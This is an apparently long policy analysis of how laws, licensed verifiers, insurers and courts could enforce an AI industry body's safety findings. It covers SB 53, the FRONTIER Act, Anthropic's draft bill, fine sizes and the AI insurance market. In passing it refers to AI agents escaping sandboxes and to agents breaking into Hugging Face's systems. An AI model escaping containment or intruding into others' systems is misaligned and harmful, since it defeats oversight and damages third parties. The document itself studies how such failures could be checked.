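California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a developer's published safety framework legally binding. It applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

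New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

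None of the three makes a collective body's finding binding. But SB 53 requires a developer to explain in its framework how it incorporates industry-consensus best practices. If a developer wrote there that it would not release a model that had failed SAFA's tests, California could fine it for releasing one. This approach is weak because the developer chooses what to write, and the prospect of a fine encourages it to make vague promises rather than precise ones.

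The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act on a broken promise, even if no state required the company to make it. Federal law has long prohibited deceptive business practices, including statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The White House accord is not legally enforceable, but a signatory that falsely told its customers it had hired an outside auditor could face a deception case.

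The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It first obtains an order, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion, about 9 per cent of the previous year's revenue, for violating that order. The penalty was large enough to matter but came seven years after the order. Deception law also suits safety promises less well than privacy promises, because a customer choosing a coding assistant may not care how its developer tests whether it could help someone make biological weapons, and the people such a weapon would harm may not be customers.

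### The FRONTIER Act and licensed verifiers

The main federal proposal would add an outside assessor to judge whether a developer's promises are good enough. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, divides companies that train models above 10²⁶ operations into three groups. All of them would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor each year to check their compliance. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the Department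 of Commerce.

An auditor would ask whether a company follows its framework. An IVO would ask whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The process would run as follows:

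1. An applicant for a licence shows Commerce that it is independent of the AI industry and submits its methods for approval.
2. The developer gives its IVO access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
3. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, listing any weaknesses and the corrections it recommends.
4. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
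5. Within 30 days of the report, the developer sends Commerce the IVO's opinion and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

This would make it hard for a developer to hide a bad assessment, but the developer might not have to act on it. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to retain an IVO, give it access or respond to its report, but no express fine for rejecting its recommendations. Commerce could fill this gap, because the bill tells it to make rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

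If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Breaking an order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

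Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes IVOs, welcomed the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that developers would still decide for themselves whether to release a risky model. Both complaints are fair, because the bill's only general condition for operating is that companies above the middle threshold register and pay a fee. The fine for not doing so is $10,000 a day.

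SAFA could not become an IVO if developers ran and paid for it, since an IVO must be independent of the industry. Its standards could still matter, because the bill requires frameworks to describe how a developer incorporates widely accepted industry practices. Commerce must also take best practices into account when it sets minimum requirements for assessments. SAFA would then draft standards, as NERC does, while licensed outsiders judged individual companies.

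The July text would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers covering catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revised text was not yet public at the end of November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The July bill has not reached a vote and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Congress would be more receptive to a new version, though the president will be the same.

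### Anthropic's rival bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require independent evaluation, and evaluators would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. But Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to stop the model, and no other federal agency could suspend one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

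*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) identifies the most important differences between Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim cites a critic's complaint that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market. The draft would also displace the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

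The draft would make an expert judgement grounds for going to court, but would give it little weight there because it instructs the judge not to defer to evaluators. FERC, by contrast, must give "due weight" to NERC. Under the draft, a judge with no training in machine learning would have to decide a technical question from scratch, perhaps while the model was already in use.

Anthropic had reasons to be wary of the executive branch. CNA reports that the Trump administration barred it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but conceded that even someone who took safety seriously might limit emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse. He also thought the draft was better than the Act on auditors' access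 to information, in remarks quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Anthropic promised to revise its draft bill after the criticism, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company wanted states to keep a role in areas such as standards for evaluators. He also said the aim was for Commerce to go to court with an evaluator's assessment behind it, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. A simple amendment would serve that aim by letting the judge presume an evaluator's finding correct unless the developer showed otherwise.

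### How large a fine has to be

In the earlier example of five developers, a firm gained $100 million by declining a precaution. If the chance of detection is one in four, a fine must exceed $400 million, four times that gain, to change the firm's decision.

New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. At the same 25% chance of detection, its expected cost is $250,000, so it would sway only a developer that stood to lose less than that, on balance, by taking the precaution. The table shows what it would take for other penalties to reach $400 million.

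| Penalty | Maximum | What it takes to reach $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | Not possible with one violation |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO duties | $1 million a day | 400 days |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | $10 million a day | 40 days |
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue | Annual revenue of $13.3 billion |

These are maximums, and a regulator may ask for much less. But one course of conduct can involve several violations, and a public finding may also drive away a developer's customers. The state fines also seem more reasonable for the duties they mostly cover. Publishing a framework or filing an incident report probably costs a large developer well under $1 million, so a fine of that size can be enough to make it comply, though it is far too small to make a company delay a flagship model.

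Better detection reduces the fine needed. If evaluators working inside the company raised the chance of detection to 90%, a fine of about $111 million would be enough. Requiring a model to pass an assessment before it could be sold would work better still, because a company cannot sell a model to the public in secret. The penalty would also grow with the model's value, since delaying a more valuable model costs the company more. This is the advantage of a permit over a fine, but it also makes a mistaken refusal very expensive.

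### Would the industry capture its overseers?

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees. One example is FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding half of the available prices for most of the leading shares, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to follow up warning signs and that dealers had too much influence over it. The SEC censured the NASD, which agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and separated its regulatory work from running the market.

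The case supports both sides, because the government supervisor did correct the industry body's failure, but only after two academics had found the pattern in public price data. Outsiders have no comparable data on unreleased AI models. Publishing redacted versions of the evaluators' reports, as the FRONTIER Act would require, would at least give outsiders something to check.

Capture could also happen because developers choose and pay their evaluators, and may avoid strict ones. Bullock predicts that under Anthropic's draft, auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, instead expects competition among IVOs to reward good work, since no developer wants a verifier that is slow, incompetent or expensive. To guard against capture, the FRONTIER Act lets Commerce refuse an IVO a licence for lack of independence,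 and requires it to revoke the licence if models the IVO has verified prove inadequately safe and the IVO had not warned of the problem.

Revocation is a weak threat where disasters are rare. Suppose a strict IVO's client has a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, and a lax one's client has a 2 per cent chance. After ten years, the strict IVO has a 90 per cent chance of a clean record and the lax one has an 82 per cent chance, so a decade of results would hardly distinguish them. Commerce would have to judge the quality of the work directly, by repeating some of the tests. The bill lets Commerce order additional assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings.

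### Does anyone know enough?

A regulator that relies on private experts still needs to recognise bad advice. FERC had engineers who could tell NERC that more than half of its approved standards needed work. In AI, even private expertise is at an early stage. Gillian Hadfield, who helped to devise IVOs and was one of Askell's co-authors, admits that nobody can yet say when a system has been tested enough to call it safe. She argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that this is a reason to license verifiers, because guaranteed demand would draw money and talent into a field that depends on a few small organisations.

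Her argument is plausible as a forecast, but it does not help with models that developers release before the field has grown. Under the July bill, Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to retain an IVO. Even if Commerce issued that licence the day its rules came out, assessments might not start until about 18 months after the bill became law. State laws, as ARI points out, would lose their force immediately. Keeping them in force until the IVOs were at work would prevent this gap.

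The shortage of expertise affects some findings much more than others. An evaluator can establish that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, or that an agent escaped from its sandbox, without a mature science of AI safety, but would need one to show that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For now, regulators have better grounds for attaching automatic penalties to plain failures, such as skipped tests and sandbox escapes, than to broader verdicts on safety, which are better treated as reasons to investigate.

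### When the government changes its mind

A backstop works only while a company expects the government to use it. A new administration can reduce the probability of a penalty (*p* in the earlier condition for obeying a finding, *B* + *pS* > *C*) almost to zero without repealing anything.

The Trump administration has already tried to weaken state rules. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's senate that the state's frontier AI bill was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In July the FTC, which would have to bring any federal case over a broken safety promise, sought comment on a policy statement arguing that federal law can override some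 state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC disputes the agency's authority to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

A government can also use its powers too freely. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw a model in June, the company objected that the government had shown almost none of its evidence. Hadfield takes no side, but writes that there was no neutral way to settle the dispute. A published finding by an independent evaluator would help, because officials would have to explain any decision that departed from it.

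One response to both dangers is to let several enforcers act on the same finding. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sue over many violations, so a developer could not rely on a friendly administration in Washington. But only the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders, and the Secretary would also appoint the official who licenses IVOs. By contrast, no party may hold more than three of the five seats on the SEC or FERC, although a president can leave the other seats empty. Letting stronger state laws survive, as Trahan now proposes, would protect the public from federal neglect more than any of the fines in the July bill would, but developers would have to follow several sets of rules.

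## How insurers can enforce an industry body's judgements

An insurer that covers a developer's accidents loses money when they happen, so it has a reason to find out how careful the developer is, even if a new administration stops enforcing a safety law. SAFA's findings could help it do so, much as INPO's inspection reports help NEIL, the nuclear industry's mutual insurer.

### What an insurer can do with a finding

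Suppose SAFA finds that a developer's test environments cannot reliably contain its agents. An insurer can refuse the developer's application for cover, or accept it on condition that the developer rebuilds those environments. It can charge a higher premium until the developer finishes the work. It can also raise the deductible, the part of each loss that the developer pays itself. During the policy, the insurer can send engineers to inspect. After an accident, it can reject the claim if the developer broke the policy's terms.

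Refusing cover hurts only a company that needs it. Oil tankers need liability insurance because nearly all major oil ports require it. In 2012 the United States and its allies cut off that insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports plummeted, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Frontier developers need some insurance too, since large customers expect their suppliers to have general liability and cyber policies. But Trout points out that those policies almost certainly exclude the failure of critical infrastructure and similar disasters, so a developer can do business without any cover for the accidents that matter most here.

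David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could help enforce the White House accord. If a company's staff reported a safety problem under the accord, an insurer might in some circumstances use the report to deny cover to the company's directors and officers, who would then be personally exposed to lawsuits (Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). That risk would get executives' attention, but it would also give them a reason to discourage staff from putting problems in writing.

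### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance can make a company less careful because somebody else pays for the accident, a problem known as moral hazard. In the earlier example of five developers, a $300 million precaution saves a developer $200 million in expected losses, so the developer gains $100 million by declining it. If an insurer agreed to pay half of any loss, the precaution would save the developer only $100 million, and the developer would gain $200 million by declining it.

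A perfectly informed insurer could correct this by taking $100 million off the premium of any developer that took the precaution. But that would only restore the incentive the developer had before it bought insurance. Insurance can make a company safer than it would otherwise be only if the company had too little reason to be careful before it was insured.

Trout's test for whether insurance reduces harm on balance starts from this point. The first step is to identify whatever is already making companies careless, such as a race for customers, overconfident founders, or damages larger than a company could pay. The second is to ask whether insurers would do enough to outweigh the moral hazard they create. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurer, but he completed the research before he joined, and AIUC did not fund it.

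A premium can help with the first three problems because it turns a remote and disputed loss into a bill due this year, which even a founder who thinks a catastrophe is impossible has to pay. On the second step, Trout finds that insurers try hardest when a single claim could ruin them, and when they have a few large clients rather than thousands of small ones. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention.

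Trout thinks the largest technology companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that insurers could cover for any one company, but he was less sure that start-ups could. In 2025, when Anthropic was valued at about $60 billion, he counted it as a start-up. By October 2026 analysts expected its stock market listing to value it at more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Damages of $20 billion are therefore much less likely to bankrupt it now, and the case for insuring it depends more on the arguments about the race and overconfidence.

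The evidence Trout cites from other industries is mixed. In the 1990s Michigan closed a state fund that had paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks, so tank owners had to buy private insurance priced according to risk. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) found that this reduced leaks by more than 20 per cent. When Texas made oil and gas producers post financial guarantees for clean-up costs, about 6 per cent of them left the industry. Judson Boomhower (2019) found that these were mostly small firms, often with poor environmental records, and that pollution fell sharply. But Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found that car insurance led to more deaths on American roads.

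The Michigan result gives Trout only limited support, because the state fund was itself a kind of insurance. It shows that insurance priced by risk is better than insurance that isn't, but not whether either is better than no insurance. The Texas study is more relevant to AI, because many of the producers had been able to escape their debts through bankruptcy.

### Ships and their certificates

Insurers have relied on others' safety judgements longest in shipping. A classification society writes technical rules for ships, surveys each ship during construction and periodically afterwards, and certifies that it complies. The shipowner chooses and pays the society. Hull insurance normally ends if a ship loses its certificate, and the mutual insurers that cover most shipowners' liabilities also require one. Flag states, the countries where owners register their ships, require certificates too,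 and many delegate their own safety surveys to the societies.

Insurers originally ran the ship-grading system. In 1760 the underwriters who met at Lloyd's coffee house in London set up a society to grade ships for their own use. Shipowners disliked the grades and started a rival register in 1799. The two registers competed until both were nearly bankrupt, then merged in 1834 under a committee that included owners as well as underwriters. The new society charged owners for its surveys.

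Classification gave insurers and governments around the world a standard they could all use without each having to inspect every ship. Shipping also became much safer. The insurer Allianz calculated that annual losses fell from about one ship in 100 in 1912 to about one in 670 in 2009. Radar, satellite navigation and better weather forecasts must explain part of this improvement, and nobody has worked out how much is due to the classification societies.

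The weakness of relying on classification societies is that a shipowner who faces expensive repairs can look for a more lenient one. In December 1999 the tanker *Erika*, which was 24 years old, broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Its owner had switched it to a new society, RINA of Italy, the year before. RINA had certified the ship as seaworthy, and the French courts later convicted RINA over the spill. By the early 1990s, London insurers already trusted the societies' certificates so little that they were sending their own surveyors to inspect older ships.

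The leading classification societies now require a ship to complete any overdue repairs before it switches societies. European port authorities also inspect foreign ships themselves and publish how often they detain ships certified by each society. AI has no equivalent of a port inspector, who can board a ship even if its certificate is valid. If insurers began to require a certificate from SAFA's auditors, they would need a way to check it, such as repeating a sample of the tests.

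### Boilers

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after exploding boilers on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,100 people. Its own engineers inspected a boiler before the company would insure it and came back regularly. If they found a dangerous fault, the owner had to repair it or lose the cover. Customers paid for the inspections at least as much as for the promise of compensation. The company also collected records of explosions and drew up standards for building boilers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) cites boiler inspection as one of several cases in which insurers made a dangerous technology safer.

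However, an owner with a bad boiler could avoid inspection by going without insurance, and at least 10,000 boilers exploded in North America between 1870 and 1910. Inspectors also missed defects. In 1905 an explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The probable cause was a crack hidden in an overlapping seam, where a routine inspection was unlikely to find it. The remedy was to join the plates differently. Massachusetts imposed rules on boiler construction in 1907, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code that states and cities gradually wrote into law.

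Insurers supplied most of the inspectors, but a law was needed to make unwilling owners have their boilers inspected. Most American states now let an insurer's engineer who holds a state commission carry out the required inspections. Boiler explosions became rare after the codes spread, and better steel and welding also helped.

### Who should choose the certifier?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would license private verifiers, developers would choose and pay the organisation that assesses them. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that issued securities could shop around for a good rating, so the agencies had a commercial incentive to rate generously. He doubts the government could prevent similar leniency among verifiers by revoking licences, because a regulator that could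 check the verifiers' judgements would have little need for them.

Weil's alternative is to require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurer verify them or hire someone else to. An insurer that passed a dangerous developer would pay for the mistake. The government would have to decide how much cover to require and check that insurers were solvent, which it already knows how to do.

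Defenders of developer-paid certification often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose customers are manufacturers and whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Weil replies that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, because they lost money when faulty wiring burned buildings down. Manufacturers pay today, but people who buy a toaster want the mark to be reliable because the toaster might electrocute them. An AI developer's customers have less reason to care whether certification prevents cyberattacks on other people.

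Weil is right that an insurer has more to lose than a paid auditor, but it can still be tempted to be lenient. An insurer that is too strict loses the client this year, while a lenient one, like a lax verifier, may go decades without a catastrophe that exposes its error, and by then the managers who sold the policy may have retired. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

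A common fund that selects and pays assessors would be a simpler way to stop developers from shopping for an easy one. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes such a fund, run by an independent non-profit organisation. The assessors would have no financial stake in being right, but no developer could fire them for being strict. SAFA could adopt this approach without waiting for a law or an insurance market, by collecting fees from its members and assigning the assessors itself.

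Supporters of licensed verifiers also see a role for insurance. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes compulsory verification for catastrophic risks. For ordinary harm to people and property, verification would be voluntary, with easier access to insurance as one of the rewards. Miles Brundage, one of Askell's co-authors, founded an institute to promote independent audits and expects insurers to create demand for them, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AIUC, which would gain business if he is right, helps fund the institute.

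### How much cover it would take

In the base example, a developer gains $100 million by declining the precaution. If the precaution is a yearly cost, an insurer could remove the incentive to decline it by charging a careless developer over $100 million more per year than a careful one, provided it could always tell them apart.

The largest discount an insurer can afford to give for a precaution is the reduction in the chance of a claim multiplied by the amount it would have to pay. The precaution in the example cuts the risk by 1 percentage point, so it justifies a $100 million discount only on a policy of at least $10 billion. The table compares that $10 billion with the cover on offer or under discussion, assuming that an accident would use up the whole policy.

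| Policy | Cover | Discount justified by the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's policy for AI errors | $50 million | $0.5 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover in 2025 | $300 million | $3 million |
| Trout's proposed minimum | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Enough to close the gap | $10 billion | $100 million |

The policy would also have to cover harm to outsiders that the developer would otherwise not expect to pay for. If it covered the developer's own losses, the developer would have less reason to prevent them, and this moral hazard would cancel the incentive created by the discount. Covering harm to outsiders requires a law that makes developers liable for it, and Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance is unlikely to work without one.

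Cover of $10 billion is conceivable, but not for AI at present. Trout finds that the largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and that some companies combine several to reach the low tens of billions. Insurers told him they might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for an AI catastrophe, at a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. He expects that nobody would sell much more than $500 million. At 10 per cent, a $500 million policy costs $50 million a year, so even giving careful developers free cover would create only half the difference needed.

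### The insurance market in 2025 and 2026

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* recounts an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering setting aside some of its investors' money to pay for lawsuits. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that accounts of the amount differed. Either way, the cover was small compared with the claims that developers already face, such as the $1.5 billion that Anthropic had agreed to pay over pirated books.

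A year later there were more products, but none offered enough cover for a frontier developer. Hindustan Times reported in October 2026 that Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models had a limit of $50 million. The head of Testudo, a British start-up that insures AI, said the biggest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Google had arranged for Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re to offer AI cover through its cloud business, though Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* describes such arrangements as exceptions.

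Meanwhile, many insurers were preparing to leave AI out of their ordinary policies. The organisation that writes standard policy wording for American insurers issued optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Hunton's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS cites a report from April that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests.

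A filing lets an insurer exclude AI, but many that filed had not yet done so. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that exclusions would be a backward step and that it would advise clients to buy from other insurers. Most of these policies belong to businesses that use AI rather than to the companies that build it. If the exclusions spread, a hospital or bank might buy less AI, or insist on a supplier that could prove its product was safe. That would put some pressure on developers, but mainly over faults that affect their customers.

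On 26 October, Anthropic filed the registration document for its share listing, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. In the document, Anthropic warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted by CBS News. It also calls the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving", National Law Review reports. Companies going public list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. The warning alone would therefore prove little, but the brokers and insurers who sell the cover agree with it.

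### The lesson of cyber insurance

Insurers have sold policies against hacking and data breaches for more than two decades. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that these policies did little to make companies more secure and that AI insurance would probably do no better.

They blame poor information above all. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers could not tell how common they were, and hackers kept changing their methods. Insurers judged a client's security mostly from long questionnaires, which missed important technical details. An insurer that asked for a proper inspection risked losing the client to a less demanding competitor. Many therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security saved little on insurance.

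Insurers also didn't know which safeguards worked, partly because the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes kept the investigators' findings out of the record in case a court asked to see them. This reduced the client's liability but made the next attack harder to prevent. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problem with AI, where outsiders often can't see incidents and experts agree even less about which safeguards to require. They prefer laws such as California's SB 53, which make companies report incidents so that insurers and regulators can learn from them.

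Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their clients' systems continuously instead of using a yearly questionnaire, and they have agreed to require certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making that control standard. An AI insurer could start with better methods because it can test a model at little cost by attacking it, whereas nobody can safely test a reactor by trying to cause a meltdown.

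Trout also notes that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017 two worldwide attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers' losses came to only 32.4 per cent of their premiums that year. Ransomware claims then rose so fast that many clients' premiums doubled or tripled around 2020, which Trout attributes to the pandemic. This record shows that insurers can charge enough in total to cover their claims. As he concedes, it is little evidence of whether they can tell a careful client from a careless one, and they stayed profitable partly by excluding catastrophes from their cover.

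Finally, he argues that even crude premiums discourage excessive activity, because a developer that deploys more AI pays more. The effect on frontier developers would be slight. A 10 per cent premium on a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, while Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

Schwarcz and Wolff are more convincing about premiums, and Trout is more convincing about conditions. An insurer doesn't need to know the exact probability of a disaster to demand that a developer isolate its test environments from the internet. Schwarcz and Wolff object partly that insurers don't know what to demand, and a collective body could help with that. If SAFA published a list of safeguards that its members' engineers agreed were necessary, insurers could write those safeguards into their policies.

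### A broad mandate or a narrow one

Developers have little reason to insure against damages they could never pay, so both Weil and Trout would make insurance compulsory. Trout argues that the design of the law matters a great deal. An important difference between his examples of a bad law and a good one is how they treat pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Google and Microsoft already have captives of this kind.

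| | Broad mandate | Trout's narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that deploy AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion |
| Exclusions for catastrophes | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Pure captives | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Likely insurer | Several general insurers | One specialist, ideally a mutual |

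Trout expects little from the broad version. Insurers would compete for the new market by selling cheap policies, wait for claims to come in before working out the right price, and spend little on inspecting thousands of small clients. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own, so they would still be covering their losses with their own money. Nobody would study catastrophes, because the policies would exclude them.

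Under the narrow version, one insurer would have a few enormous clients and could not safely wait for the first claim. No ordinary insurer would sell such a policy today, so Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did with NEIL. If they refused, the government could make insurance companies form a joint pool and sell the cover at a higher price. He prefers a mutual because its owners profit from preventing accidents and understand the technology. They could also lend it engineers, as INPO's members do.

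A mutual with five members would spread the risk very little. If each paid $200 million a year, they would need two years to save enough for one $2 billion claim, and they would have to cover most of a claim in the first month themselves. Trout accepts that pooling works badly for rare catastrophes, but he thinks the point of the mutual is to give rivals a financial reason to inspect one another.

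AI developers may not want an insurer owned by their rivals to inspect them. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points to large American law firms, which compete hard but have formed mutuals to insure themselves against malpractice claims, and suggests that developers might do the same if the law made them share the cost of one another's disasters. The precedent is encouraging, but an insurer can check how a law firm handles conflicts of interest without learning anything that would help another firm win its clients. A mutual that inspected frontier models would need staff who could keep each developer's secrets from the other owners.

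The mandate would have the most force if the mutual could refuse cover. On a $2 billion policy, the discount for the precaution in the example is only $20 million, a fifth of what it would take to change the developer's mind. But if a developer could not lawfully operate without insurance, and the mutual would not insure it without the precaution, a developer that rejected the precaution would have to shut down. Insurance would then work like a licence, as it does for a nuclear operator that needs NEIL's cover. This would also let a few established companies decide whether a newcomer could compete, so somebody outside the industry would have to hear appeals.

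A mutual might also keep its standards low. In many cases a company is liable only if it was less careful than is normal in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry would have a reason to bring the worst members up to the norm but little reason to raise the norm, since that could expose its other members to lawsuits. Partly for this reason, Trout thinks insurance works best where companies are liable for the harm they cause whether or not they were at fault.

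### Disasters too large to insure

Some losses would be more than a mutual could pay. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Weil thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. An insurer that would go bankrupt in such a disaster has no more reason than the developer to price the risk properly. If it holds $2 billion, it would lose the same amount in a $2 billion accident as in a $2 trillion one.

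Several people have therefore called for a government backstop, a promise of public money once private cover runs out. The usual precedent is terrorism insurance. Insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it, which delayed construction projects whose lenders required it. Congress responded in 2002 with a law that commits the government to paying part of very large claims and caps total payments at $100 billion a year. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar arrangement for AI, with layers of private and public cover like those in the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents.

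CSIS mainly worries that businesses will stop adopting AI if they cannot insure it. A government backstop would help, but one that cost developers nothing would reward the riskiest of them, because taxpayers would bear the worst losses. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout suggests that the government act as insurer of last resort and discourage risk by charging each developer a fee based on the risk it creates. To set the fee, the government would have to estimate the probability of events that have never happened, which the insurers had declined to do.

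Trout would spend the fees on safety research, using a formula called quadratic financing. Developers contribute to the projects they find useful, and public money tops up each project to the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project that receives $4 million from one developer gets no top-up, since the square root of 4 is 2, and 2 squared is 4. If four developers give $1 million each, the square roots add up to 4, so the project receives $16 million, including $12 million of public money. The formula therefore favours research that benefits many developers, which each of them would otherwise leave to the others.

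Weil would keep public oversight of the most extreme risks, whatever insurers do. He expects insurance to help reduce those risks indirectly, because many precautions prevent both moderate and extreme disasters. Better containment would have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, and it might stop a far worse incident. But a precaution that helped only against disasters too large to insure would not earn a developer a discount.

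## How courts can use an industry body's judgements

An insurer has little reason to charge careless developers more unless a court would make them pay for the harm they cause. In the United States, whether a court would do so depends mostly on tort law, which lets people claim damages from whoever injured them or damaged their property, even without a contract between them. A company in Hugging Face's position could therefore sue a developer whose agents broke into its systems. The judge and jury could consider SAFA's findings about that developer without a legislature first giving those findings legal force.

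### How a court decides whether a developer was careless

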